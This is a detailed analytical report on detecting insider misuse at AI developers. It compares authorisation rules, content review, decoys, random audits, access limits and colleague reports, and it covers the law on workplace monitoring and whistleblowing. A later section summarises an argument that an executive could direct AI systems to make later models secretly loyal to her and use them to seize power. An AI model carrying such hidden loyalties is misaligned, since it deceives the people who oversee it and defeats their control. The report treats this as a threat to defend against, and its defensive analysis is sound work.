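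Each missing figure makes the others harder to interpret. Readers need the group size to make sense of a threshold and the outcomes to make sense of a flag count. Even a high rate of confirmed cases could be misleading if the company counted people who had broken a minor rule, such as one against keeping work files on a personal laptop, together with people who had tried to steal a model.

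## What can be used instead of outlier flags, or alongside them?

A company can look for misuse without comparing staff with their peers. It can check whether staff had permission for what they did, read what they asked its models to do, plant files that nobody has a reason to open, or audit people at random. It can also make misuse harder to carry out and easier for colleagues to report. Rules and access limits are probably the best place to start, because an investigator can often confirm a breach by looking up a record, whereas an outlier flag shows only that someone is different.

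### Rules tied to authorisation

An authorisation rule flags an action that the person's role does not permit or that no approved project explains. Suppose 60 people at the example company may use a helpful-only model, and each approval names a project and an end date. The software flags any query from someone outside the 60, from someone whose project doesn't need the model, or from someone whose approval has expired. An engineer who builds billing software would trigger a flag with her first query.

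RAND (2024) recommends that nobody have permanent access to model weights and that people renew their permission periodically. At a higher security level, it also recommends keeping a list of well-understood ways that people and systems interact with the weights. Any other interaction raises an alert, and staff then either add it to the list or treat it as a breach. RAND calls this anomaly detection, but it compares behaviour with a list that staff have checked rather than with the average behaviour of colleagues.

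These rules work well against theft, because a copy of the weights either has an approval or doesn't. They also limit who can attempt harmful use of the most dangerous models. But they can't detect a biosecurity tester who uses her approved access for her own purposes, or a researcher with permission to edit training data who makes a harmful edit. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) says that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. A rule that checks each new permission might therefore catch some of them before they do harm.

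Most false alarms would probably come from out-of-date records. If 6 of the 60 people kept working after their approvals expired, the company would get 6 flags, and a message to each project's manager might resolve them. Gaps in the rules are harder to fix. *Facade*, a paper from Google, says that rules are very accurate when they target known malicious behaviour, but that attackers' tactics, internal systems and permissions change too quickly for rules to cover everything. This is the judgement of experienced engineers rather than a measured result. Martin and Mercer caution that many established practices in personnel security have only limited empirical support.

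### Reviewing what people ask a model

Content review uses a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) or a language model to assess what someone asked for. RAND recommends checking for dangerous subjects and for attempts to get around a model's safeguards or copy the model by collecting its answers. It also recommends combining each user's sessions so that small amounts of suspicious activity add up.

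Content review can catch misuse that doesn't change how much someone uses a model. Suppose an engineer sends her usual 400 queries in a week, but 12 of them ask for help attacking a power company's network. A comparison of query counts would miss her. A classifier that reads each query would need to recognise only one of the 12 to flag her. If it had an independent 30% chance of recognising each, it would have about a 99% chance of flagging her. The real chance would be lower, because a classifier that misses one request will probably miss similar ones.

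False alarms add up in the same way. Someone who sends 400 queries a week sends about 1,600 a month. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless query in 100,000, about 32 innocent people at the example company would be flagged at least once in a given month. If the rate were one in a million, about 3 would.

Legitimate safety testing causes more trouble, because a tester's requests can be identical to a misuser's. A tester who asks a model for propaganda, for example, may be doing assigned work. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used helpful-only models to test safeguard evasion and influence operations, as well as in its virology trial.

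Suppose 40 innocent people at the example company do this kind of testing. Each month the classifier flags 38 of them, along with both misusers and 3 other innocent employees. Only 2 of the 43 flags are correct, a precision of just under 5%. If the company then checked the flagged testers' requests against their written test plans and cleared all but 2 of the testers, precision would rise to 2 in 7, or 29%. But a misuser who is also a tester could be cleared if her requests resembled her plan, so someone who understands the subject should still read a sample of the requests.

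Content review is mainly a defence against harmful use. It does little about theft, which may not involve asking a model anything. It could help with sabotage if a language model also read changes to code and training data. If a company uses AI to look for sabotage in model-written code, Delaney and colleagues want it to report what share of known bad behaviour the AI catches and how often the AI raises false alarms. Those figures would be just as useful for edits by people.

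Flynt's test of language models is only indirect evidence, because the models read simulated staff records, not requests to an AI model. It did show that the wording of the instructions matters. Structured instructions helped smaller models detect the phone scam, while unstructured ones led every model he tried them on to make up vocabulary. A company should therefore test a model and its instructions together, on its own staff's harmless requests, before relying on either.

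### Checking whether someone had a reason

Context-based scoring estimates whether a person had a reason to take a particular action, regardless of how unusual that person is overall. Google's *Facade* works this way. It imitates a security analyst who looks up someone's role, team and projects before deciding whether they had a reason to open a sensitive file.

This method resembles an authorisation rule, but the software infers a person's reason for opening a file from records such as meetings and code reviews, so nobody has to write an approval for every file. It is most useful against the theft of a few valuable documents. The Google team argues that signals based on volume catch only egregious thefts, and only after they have happened. With this method, an engineer whose download total is average could still get a high score for opening one chip design.

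False alarms are likely when someone starts work that isn't in the records yet, such as helping another team after a conversation in the corridor. The method also misses misuse that fits the person's job, including most sabotage by researchers. *Facade* ignores the first person to open a new file, because there are no earlier users to compare them with. The method could help detect harmful use if a company scored how well the subjects of people's requests matched their projects, but Google's version doesn't analyze content.

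The best evidence is still Google's exercise with volunteers. Discouragingly for an AI developer, the four actions that *Facade* found by checking one in 100,000 all involved a hardware product, and none involved AI research. The method also needs past logs of mostly innocent activity. When the team added copies of the attacks to the training data, *Facade* still worked with up to four copies, but it did worse than chance with 256 or more.

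### Decoys that nobody needs to touch

A decoy is a fake file, record or password that nobody needs for their job. *Bait and Snitch* (Voris, Jermyn and colleagues) describes filling a system with false data that looks authentic and monitoring who opens it. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues) also proposes using decoys to make thieves spend time separating real information from fake. RAND's example for an AI developer is a fake copy of model weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has permission to use.

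A single contact with a decoy is strong evidence of misuse because innocent people have almost no reason to touch one. Suppose that in any given month a misuser has a 30% chance of touching a decoy and an innocent employee has a 1 in 5,000 chance. Contact then multiplies the odds of misuse by 0.3 ÷ 0.0002, or 1,500, compared with 80 for the outlier flag in the earlier example. At the example company, this raises the odds from 1:999 to 1,500:999, or a 60% probability. The company would see about one contact a month, but decoys would miss 70% of misusers in any given month.

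This advantage disappears if innocent people touch decoys more often. If employees' AI agents searched every folder they could reach and opened decoys on behalf of 1% of innocent staff, there would be about 20 innocent contacts a month, and precision would fall to 3%. Decoys caused false alarms long before AI agents existed. *Lost in Translation*, by Voris, Boggs and Stolfo, warned that false alarms could interfere with legitimate work and proposed decoys in foreign languages, which staff would presumably have less reason to open.

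Decoys work best against theft by someone who is searching or copying in bulk. If a share s of the files are fake and someone takes n files at random, her chance of taking at least one fake is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 1% of files are decoys, someone who takes 10 files has a 10% chance of taking at least one decoy, and someone who takes 300 has a 95% chance. Decoys won't catch an engineer who goes straight to the one document she wants, sends a harmful request to a model she has permission to use, or makes a harmful edit to real training data.

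The experimental evidence is encouraging but comes from artificial settings. *WiP* (2024), a paper on combining several kinds of deception, describes an experiment in which students played bankers who earned a commission for approving a loan and a larger one for misusing the bank's data to send the customer to a private lender. When 20% of the loan requests were fake, the experimenters detected all the loans that students sent to the private lender. A real company would struggle to use such a high proportion of fake files.

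Voris, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Active authentication using file system decoys and user behavior modeling*, tested decoys together with a model of each user's normal behaviour. With 160 participants, they reported detecting intrusions within 15 minutes, with 95% accuracy and at most one false alarm per 40 hours of use. If all 2,000 people at the example company worked 40 hours a week, that rate would allow up to 2,000 false alarms a week. The study also tested detection of intruders using someone else's account, whose behaviour is easier to distinguish from the owner's normal behaviour than a dishonest owner's is.

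Generic decoys can be recognisable, so companies have to adapt them to their own systems. *PHANTOM* (2026) reports that simulated scanning tools flagged 39% of decoys made from templates but only 13% of those tailored to an organisation. This test did not measure whether employees who know the organisation well would recognise the decoys.

The evidence is mixed on whether to tell staff about decoys. In *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (2016), people had difficulty telling fake records from real ones, and warning them that the database contained fakes did not change their behaviour. In work by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), 90% of organisations preferred not to advertise their decoys, but there was evidence that attackers lose confidence when they know a company has them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception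 Guidance*. That work is mainly about outsiders, so it may not apply to employees. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports positive results from the centre's trials, along with a warning about a false sense of security. RAND recommends decoys but adds that many experts consider them ineffective.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the company draws names by lottery, so it doesn't have to suspect anyone first. An investigator reads a sample of each selected person's queries, file transfers and edits. This can reveal harmful use, theft or sabotage if the investigator recognises it.

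The drawback is the number of audits. If 1 person in 1,000 is misusing her access, the chance that n independent audits include at least one misuser is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999), or about 3,000. That can be more than the example company's whole staff only because the formula treats each audit as a new random draw, as when a company audits different people in different months over several years. If the company instead did all its audits in a single month, without auditing any of its 2,000 people twice, it would need 1,553 audits for a 95% chance of including at least one of its 2 misusers.

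At 50 audits a month, 3,000 would take five years. If investigators recognised misuse only half the time, the company would need about 6,000 audits and ten years.

Audits are more useful for estimating the base rate, because suspicion doesn't influence who gets audited. If 3,000 perfect audits found 3 cases, the estimate would be 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.29%. If they found none, the company could be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.1%. Audits can also reveal cases that the company's other methods missed, although a handful of cases would give only a rough idea of how many those methods miss.

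Random audits produce false accusations too. If investigators wrongly suspected 1% of the innocent people they audited, then in 3,000 audits they would suspect about 30 innocent people and at most about 3 misusers. An ambiguous finding therefore needs a second check, just as an outlier flag does.

A company can get more from the same effort by auditing the people whose access could do the most harm. Auditing all 60 people with helpful-only access every quarter would take only 20 audits a month. RAND recommends continuous manual checks on a sample of interactions with the weights, chosen at random or by judgement. Reviews of audit records uncovered some of the misuse that the US National Security Agency confirmed, but those reviews may not have been random.

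### Making misuse harder

Limiting access can prevent misuse without identifying the misuser. For its third security level, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel with limited output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. At the example company, the limit on copying alone would leave 1,980 people unable to copy the weights without getting around the access controls.

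Limits on data transfers make theft slower. In one of RAND's examples, a server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. Copying one terabyte of model weights at that rate would take about 285 years. In another example, each approved researcher gets 1 gigabyte a month, so one person would need 83 years, but 50 people working together would need only 20 months. RAND advises companies to assume that the weights are at most a tenth of their actual size, because a partial or less precise copy could still be dangerous. On that assumption, the 50 people would need at most two months, so the company would need a lower quota or fewer approved researchers.

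A limit on data would not stop someone from making a dozen harmful requests. To prevent those, the company has to limit who can use its least restricted models. Forethought, in its work on how a small group could use AI to seize power, suggests allowing access to such models only through monitored interfaces or with permission from several people. It adds that developers could avoid training them at all, although evaluators would then lose a way to measure what a model can do without its safeguards. Forethought also warns that technical staff often fine-tune models (train them further) for research, and that this could create a model that breaks its original rules. A list of who may use the official helpful-only model would not cover the new one.

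Approval by a second person is one of the few defences aimed directly at sabotage. RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code. For a higher level of security, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so that others have time to object. Copying the full weights would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Forethought recommends that different teams control different stages of development.

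If two reviewers each had a 50% chance of noticing a harmful edit, they would catch 75% of such edits working independently, but fewer if the second relied on the first one's approval. A misuser who could choose her own reviewer might choose an accomplice, while a colleague assigned at random at the example company has only a 1 in 1,999 chance of being the other misuser.

Prevention can wrongly block or delay legitimate work. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work, would break its rules because they need full access to the weights. Its recommendations come mostly from interviews with about 30 experts, who disagreed about important details. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed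 about whether limits on output work at all. Access limits reduce the number of people who could steal a model, but nobody has measured how much theft they prevent at AI developers.

### Reports from colleagues

Colleagues can notice things that no log records, such as an engineer boasting about starting a rival company. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to give staff an easy way to report concerns, although the people who noticed something did not necessarily report it. The figure also covers only convicted people, so it can't be used to work out how many innocent people behaved in the same way.

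A report is stronger evidence of misuse when innocent staff rarely worry their colleagues. If 40% of misusers and 4% of innocent staff worry a colleague in a given month, and colleagues report all of them, the example company would receive about 81 reports, of which about 1 would concern a misuser. The 4% is invented, but it shows why a report, like a flag, should lead to a discreet check and not an accusation. Some reports will also come from grudges or misunderstandings.

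Reports can help with all three harms if someone sees the warning signs. A teammate might question a strange change to a dataset but is unlikely to know what a colleague asks a model late at night. Delaney and colleagues also recommend confidential channels for employees who think someone is targeting them. An engineer threatened by a foreign intelligence service could then ask for help before doing anything wrong.

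A reporting channel is useful only if people trust it. RAND recommends telling staff how to report suspicions outside the company if a senior official is involved, and Forethought recommends protection from retaliation. RAND also suggests that companies stage suspicious approaches to their staff and count how many are reported. This would measure only whether people report strangers, and they may be more reluctant to report a friend.

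### Where peer comparison still helps

The table compares these methods with peer comparison:

| Method | Works best against | Typical false alarm | What it tends to miss | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation rules | Theft and use of restricted models | An expired approval | Misuse within someone's job | Engineers' experience |
| Content review | Harmful use | Approved safety testing | Theft that involves no model | Tests on simulated staff records |
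| Context-based scoring | Theft of a few documents | A new collaboration | Misuse of files relevant to the job | Google's test of its own system |
| Decoys | Searching and bulk copying | An AI agent that opens everything | Someone who knows what she wants | Small experiments, with experts divided |
| Random audits | All three harms, but slowly | Work that looks odd to an outsider | Anyone not audited | Sampling theory |
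| Access limits and two-person approval | Theft and sabotage | Blocked or delayed work | Harmful use by approved people | Expert judgement |
| Reports from colleagues | Harm with visible warning signs | A grudge or misunderstanding | Misuse that nobody sees | Convicted cases |
| Peer comparison | Bulk copying and heavy use | Unusual but legitimate work | Misuse that looks ordinary | Simulated misuse in real and invented logs |

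Peer comparison can help investigators decide which cases to check first. Suppose authorisation rules produce 30 flags in a day and investigators have time for 12. Most of the 30 people may have forgotten to renew an approval, but one of them also moved twenty times as much data as her teammates, so it makes sense to check her first. If the ranking is wrong, some cases will wait longer, but nobody is in the queue merely for being unusual.

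It can also show when a rule needs correcting. If nine members of a team of ten break the same rule in the same week, the team's work has probably changed in a way the rule doesn't account for. Investigators should confirm this with someone outside the team, in case its members are colluding.

The strongest reason to keep peer comparison is that it can find misuse nobody has written a rule for. When a company introduces a new internal tool, it may have no rules or decoys for it and no history of who normally uses it. If 200 people use the tool to summarise meeting notes and one person uses it to summarise 900 research documents, a comparison could reveal the difference within days. An investigator can then ask that person why, and if the company decides to forbid that use, it can write a rule.

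## What does flagging do to employees, and who monitors the people in charge?

The example company would raise about 240 wrongful flags a year. Most would probably be for people whose jobs or circumstances make their activity unusual, including some of the staff who check whether its models are safe. Executives and administrators can do more damage than most employees, but they may be able to stop the system from flagging them.

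### Who gets flagged for ordinary work

| Person | What looks unusual | Innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer | Requests for malware or for ways around a model's safeguards | Her job is to imitate attackers |
| Safety researcher | Training a model on harmful text | She studies how models go wrong |
| New hire | Hundreds of documents opened and almost no code written | She is learning the job |
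| Night worker | Logins at 3 a.m. | She works with an overseas office, or looks after a child by day |
| Coordinator | Files from five different projects | She keeps the five teams in step |
| Someone preparing a complaint | Old safety reports from outside her project | She is collecting evidence |

The same problem is worse for people without real peers. For the first five people in the table, an investigator can usually confirm the reason from a job description, a start date or a project record. The complaint is harder to handle fairly, because confirming that reason reveals the complaint to the investigator.

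A single threshold makes these differences worse when some groups vary more than others. Suppose the example company has 1,800 engineers and 200 safety researchers. Both groups average 400 queries a week on a normal curve, but the standard deviation is 60 for the engineers and 120 for the researchers, whose experiments come in bursts. The company flags anyone above 580 queries, which is three standard deviations above average for an engineer but only one and a half for a researcher. If misuse adds 240 queries a week, the results are:

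| | Engineers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| One line at 580: innocent people flagged | 2.4 (0.135%) | 13.4 (6.7%) |
| One line at 580: misusers caught | 84% | 69% |
| Separate lines at 580 and 760: innocent people flagged | 2.4 (0.135%) | 0.3 (0.135%) |
| Separate lines at 580 and 760: misusers caught | 84% | 16% |

When the same threshold applies to all staff, researchers are 10% of the staff but receive 85% of the false flags. A flag is also much weaker evidence of misuse for a researcher than for an engineer. If 1 person in 1,000 in each group is a misuser, about 38% of flagged engineers are misusers, compared with 1% of flagged researchers.

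Setting a separate threshold for each group equalises the false-positive rates, but the company then misses most misuse by researchers, who may have access to its least restricted models. Moving the thresholds cannot equalise both the false-positive rates and the shares of misuse missed while researchers' behaviour varies more than other employees'. The company would do better to find a measure on which researchers vary less, such as the share of their requests that match an approved test plan. It should also check who is in the group with more false flags. If they are mostly parents with irregular hours or people with a disability, the company may be breaking equality law.

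### What monitoring does to staff

Everyone at the company lives with the monitoring, including people it never flags. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 independent samples in a meta-analysis. Some came from laboratory experiments, and others from workplaces where researchers compared monitored and unmonitored staff or asked people how closely their employer monitored them. The effects are correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

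| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 16 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 34 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 32 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 11 |

Counterproductive behaviour means breaking an organisation's rules or working against its aims, for example by wasting its resources or humiliating a colleague. A correlation of 0.09 is small. If a company monitored half its staff, about 55% of the monitored half would be in the worse-behaved half of the workforce, compared with 45% of the others. Still, security teams monitor staff to reduce rule-breaking, and here monitoring goes with slightly more of it. Siegel and colleagues suggest that staff may read monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate. But almost all of these samples came from workplaces,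 and employers may monitor more where people already misbehave.

The true correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour also varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 between studies. If those correlations follow a normal curve, monitoring is associated with *less* counterproductive behaviour in roughly 29% of settings. Siegel and colleagues cite studies that found this, and others in which monitoring improved well-being and performance, especially when employers used it to help staff develop. In one experiment, airline captains cut their fuel use most when they had a target to meet. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, list worker safety and better planning among the potential benefits.

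Chase Thiel, a management researcher, has studied why monitoring might backfire. downes.ca's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* summarises two studies in which monitored employees were substantially more likely to break rules, such as by cheating on a test, stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly. *Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct. The work began with a survey of about 100 US employees, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022), and a survey of that size can't establish cause. The meta-analysis also includes work by Thiel, so his results are not entirely separate evidence.

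The effects of monitoring on employees seem to depend on how a company does it. Advisory Board (2022) describes an experiment by Thiel's team in which the administrator treated some participants more respectfully than others. Those who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of responsibility. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes where organisations monitored more openly and less invasively, and that monitoring with no explicit purpose brought no gain in performance. According to Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, monitoring harms job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish. Security monitoring has this disadvantage because it can lead to dismissal.

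These findings only partly apply to AI developers. Half of the studies in the meta-analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and much of the workplace research took place in call centres, where managers measure output. Performance targets and feedback were associated with larger drops in satisfaction, and a security system normally provides neither. We also can't learn much from slow work or petty theft about who would steal model weights. Still, Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, so a company that treats innocent people badly could add to the problem it is trying to detect.

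### The risk to whistleblowers

An employee who thinks her company is hiding a dangerous test result will probably want evidence before she reports it, and collecting it can look like theft in the logs. If the system flags her, the people she plans to complain about could learn of her plan before she reports anything.

California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. Under the text published by FindLaw, developers may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for disclosing certain information to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague who can investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act's transparency rules or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Under the definition reproduced by Counsel Stack, a risk is catastrophic only if a single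 incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They share the reports with officers and directors each quarter, but withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

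The protection has gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that it is not yet clear how broadly courts will interpret this. Other employees can still report violations of the law under California's general whistleblower rules. SB 53 does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, though an employee can also sue for damages.

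SB 53 also may not protect an employee whom the system flags while she is collecting evidence, because it forbids retaliation for disclosing information and she may not have disclosed anything yet. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, does forbid retaliation based on an employer's belief that someone may go to the authorities, but only about a suspected breach of law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive is clearer about collecting evidence. Someone who makes a protected report is not liable for having obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime.

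An outlier flag could also give a company a pretext for firing a critic, since it can say she was under investigation for unusual downloads. The best way to test that explanation is to check how the company treated other people with similar flags, which is one reason to keep records of every case. The company should also exclude visits to the reporting channel from its monitoring, because the channel is not anonymous if an analyst can see who opened it.

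### Secrecy, notice and appeal

A security team has good reasons to keep its detection thresholds and ongoing investigations secret. Insiders who know a threshold may stay below it, and someone who learns that she is under investigation can destroy evidence.

Employees have good reasons to want notice and a right of appeal. An engineer who knows the company logs her requests can keep private matters off her work account, or ask for approval before an unusual project. If she is flagged, she may be the only person who knows the innocent explanation. If the company never tells her, she can't correct a mistake that may count against her the next time.

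Being open with employees about monitoring conflicts less with detecting misuse than it seems to. A company can tell all staff what it logs, that it compares them with colleagues, who sees the results, how long it keeps them and how to appeal, while keeping the exact thresholds and the location of its decoys secret. During an investigation, it can wait a fixed period before telling the employee, and have someone outside the security team approve any extension.

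### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring staff. Consent rarely qualifies, because staff can't easily refuse, so employers usually have to show that their legitimate interests outweigh the intrusion. They must tell staff what they collect and why, collect no more than they need, and write a risk assessment before starting any monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (2023), in its guidance on monitoring workers, accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct.

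The GDPR also generally prohibits leaving decisions that seriously affect someone to software alone, so automatically suspending a flagged engineer could break this rule. Having a person make the final decision doesn't always solve the problem. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions, but people must still be able to respond, have a human intervene and contest the result.

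The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An employer that uses one must inform workers beforehand, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. A plain z-score might not count as AI under the act, but a trained model probably would. A company could argue that its system looks for security threats and does not evaluate work, though the word "behaviour" makes that argument risky. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the revised date for workplace monitoring as 2 December 2027.

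US law gives employers more freedom. Hillstead's *Weighing In on Electronic Performance Monitoring* names Connecticut, Delaware and New York among the few states that require employers to disclose how they track staff. Connecticut makes an exception when an employer has reasonable grounds to suspect illegal conduct and monitoring may produce evidence of it. California, where many AI developers are based, requires larger businesses to tell staff what personal information they collect. From January 2027, its rules will also require notice when technology largely replaces human judgement in decisions such as dismissal. None of these state laws gives employees a general right to appeal against an outlier flag, so in most of the US, whether they can appeal depends on company policy.

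### When the misuser is in charge

All these protections assume that the people running the system are honest. An administrator who can edit the logs can delete the record of what she copied. An executive who controls the security budget can have a threshold raised, stop an investigation or order one into a critic. Martin and Mercer note that insiders may have authority over others, and those others include investigators.

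Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders are among the likeliest people to commit the most serious misuse of all, seizing control of a country. The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them will refuse.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work while obeying a single person.
3. The head of an AI developer is well placed to arrange this, because she may already have access to models without safeguards or can demand it.
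4. She could order AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to her, so that it appeared to serve everyone while advancing her interests. Each generation could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that a military uses.

Step 2 also weakens ordinary security, because if AI replaces most of a developer's engineers, fewer people are left to notice a strange instruction and report it. Forethought concludes that security measures must work against even the most senior insiders.

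Several of its safeguards would make peer comparison less important. The company would log requests that could be legitimate or dangerous, and reviewers would check them against the person's official duties. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need approval from more people. Staff would take a digital fingerprint of each model after training and store it in several places, so that a later check could reveal tampering. Outside auditors would examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. AI systems would alert independent parties if anyone asked for help with a coup. No small group of executives would have much more powerful research models than everyone else.

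The most obvious objection is that leaders can remove safeguards. Forethought agrees, but replies that a company's head can't remove government oversight or technically enforced contracts alone, and that other safeguards become harder to remove once they are well established. Some leaders may also never consider seizing power unless they see an easy opportunity. Forethought also concedes that its measures could slow research, and that it is hard to distinguish someone who trains a model without safeguards for a legitimate test from someone who wants to misuse it.

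Another reason for doubt is that coups are very rare in robust democracies, as Davidson, one of the report's three authors, says in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He thinks AI could change this by replacing people whose loyalty to the law now prevents coups, such as US soldiers. His argument is about systems well beyond those of 2025, and it is based on what leaders would be able to do, since there is no record of such an attempt. The publicly known cases of misuse at AI developers involve engineers and researchers, but that is weak evidence that executives are less likely to misuse AI, because a company that doesn't monitor its executives is unlikely to discover their misuse.

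Forethought wants many employees and auditors to have access to the most powerful research models, while RAND wants very few people to be able to copy the weights. A developer can do both by letting many people use a model through a monitored interface, but each additional user is another person who could misuse it.

Independent oversight is useful even to a company that considers a coup implausible, since an executive could also steal secrets or use the monitoring system against a rival. Stix and colleagues propose an oversight board for internal deployment, supported by a team that enforces the rules on who may use a model. Such a board would add little if the chief executive could dismiss its members. At a minimum, the company should copy the logs to storage that its own administrators can't alter, require someone outside the security team to approve changes to thresholds, and send flags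 about executives to an independent director. SB 53's rule that reports be withheld from officers accused in them is a useful model. An outside auditor could test the system by staging a harmless violation from an executive's account and checking whether the flag reaches the director.

### From flag to decision

A fair procedure has to clear innocent people quickly and quietly without giving a real misuser time to finish. If software detects someone copying model weights without approval, the company should stop the transfer at once and ask questions afterwards. Most flags are less urgent, and the company can handle them in this order:

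1. **Review without a name.** A reviewer sees the activity, the person's role and the comparison with her peers, but not who she is. This doesn't work for a sole virologist, whose role identifies her, so someone from another office or an outside firm should review her case.
2. **Look for innocent explanations.** The reviewer checks for a new project, a deadline, a recent transfer, an AI agent or a stolen password, and writes down what would distinguish each from misuse. If the activity could be preparation for a complaint, the case goes to someone outside the person's chain of command.
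3. **Reveal the name only if the activity remains unexplained.** A second reviewer has to agree. The name then goes to the few people who need it, and the employee's manager is not automatically one of them.
4. **Hear from the employee.** Before any decision, she sees the main evidence and can answer it, with a colleague or adviser present if she wants one.
5. **Separate the decision from the investigation.** Someone who did not investigate the case decides what to do, and the employee can appeal to somebody else.
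6. **Record the outcome.** The file says whether the company confirmed misuse, found an innocent reason or could not tell. If it cleared her, the flag does not appear in her personnel file, and the company deletes the details after a set period.

The first two steps limit the harm most. If the reviewer cleared 15 of the 20 innocent people the example company flags each month, investigators would learn the names of about 60 innocent people a year instead of 240. The reviewer would also clear some misusers by mistake, so a second person should recheck a random sample of the closed cases.

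Someone independent of the security team and the executives should review the records every quarter. The reviewer would compare how often each group is flagged and then cleared, how long people wait for an answer, and whether anyone was flagged soon before or after making a complaint. In the earlier example, she would see about 13 safety researchers cleared for every 2 engineers, although engineers outnumber them nine to one. She should be able to have the threshold changed, and to report to the board if the company refuses.
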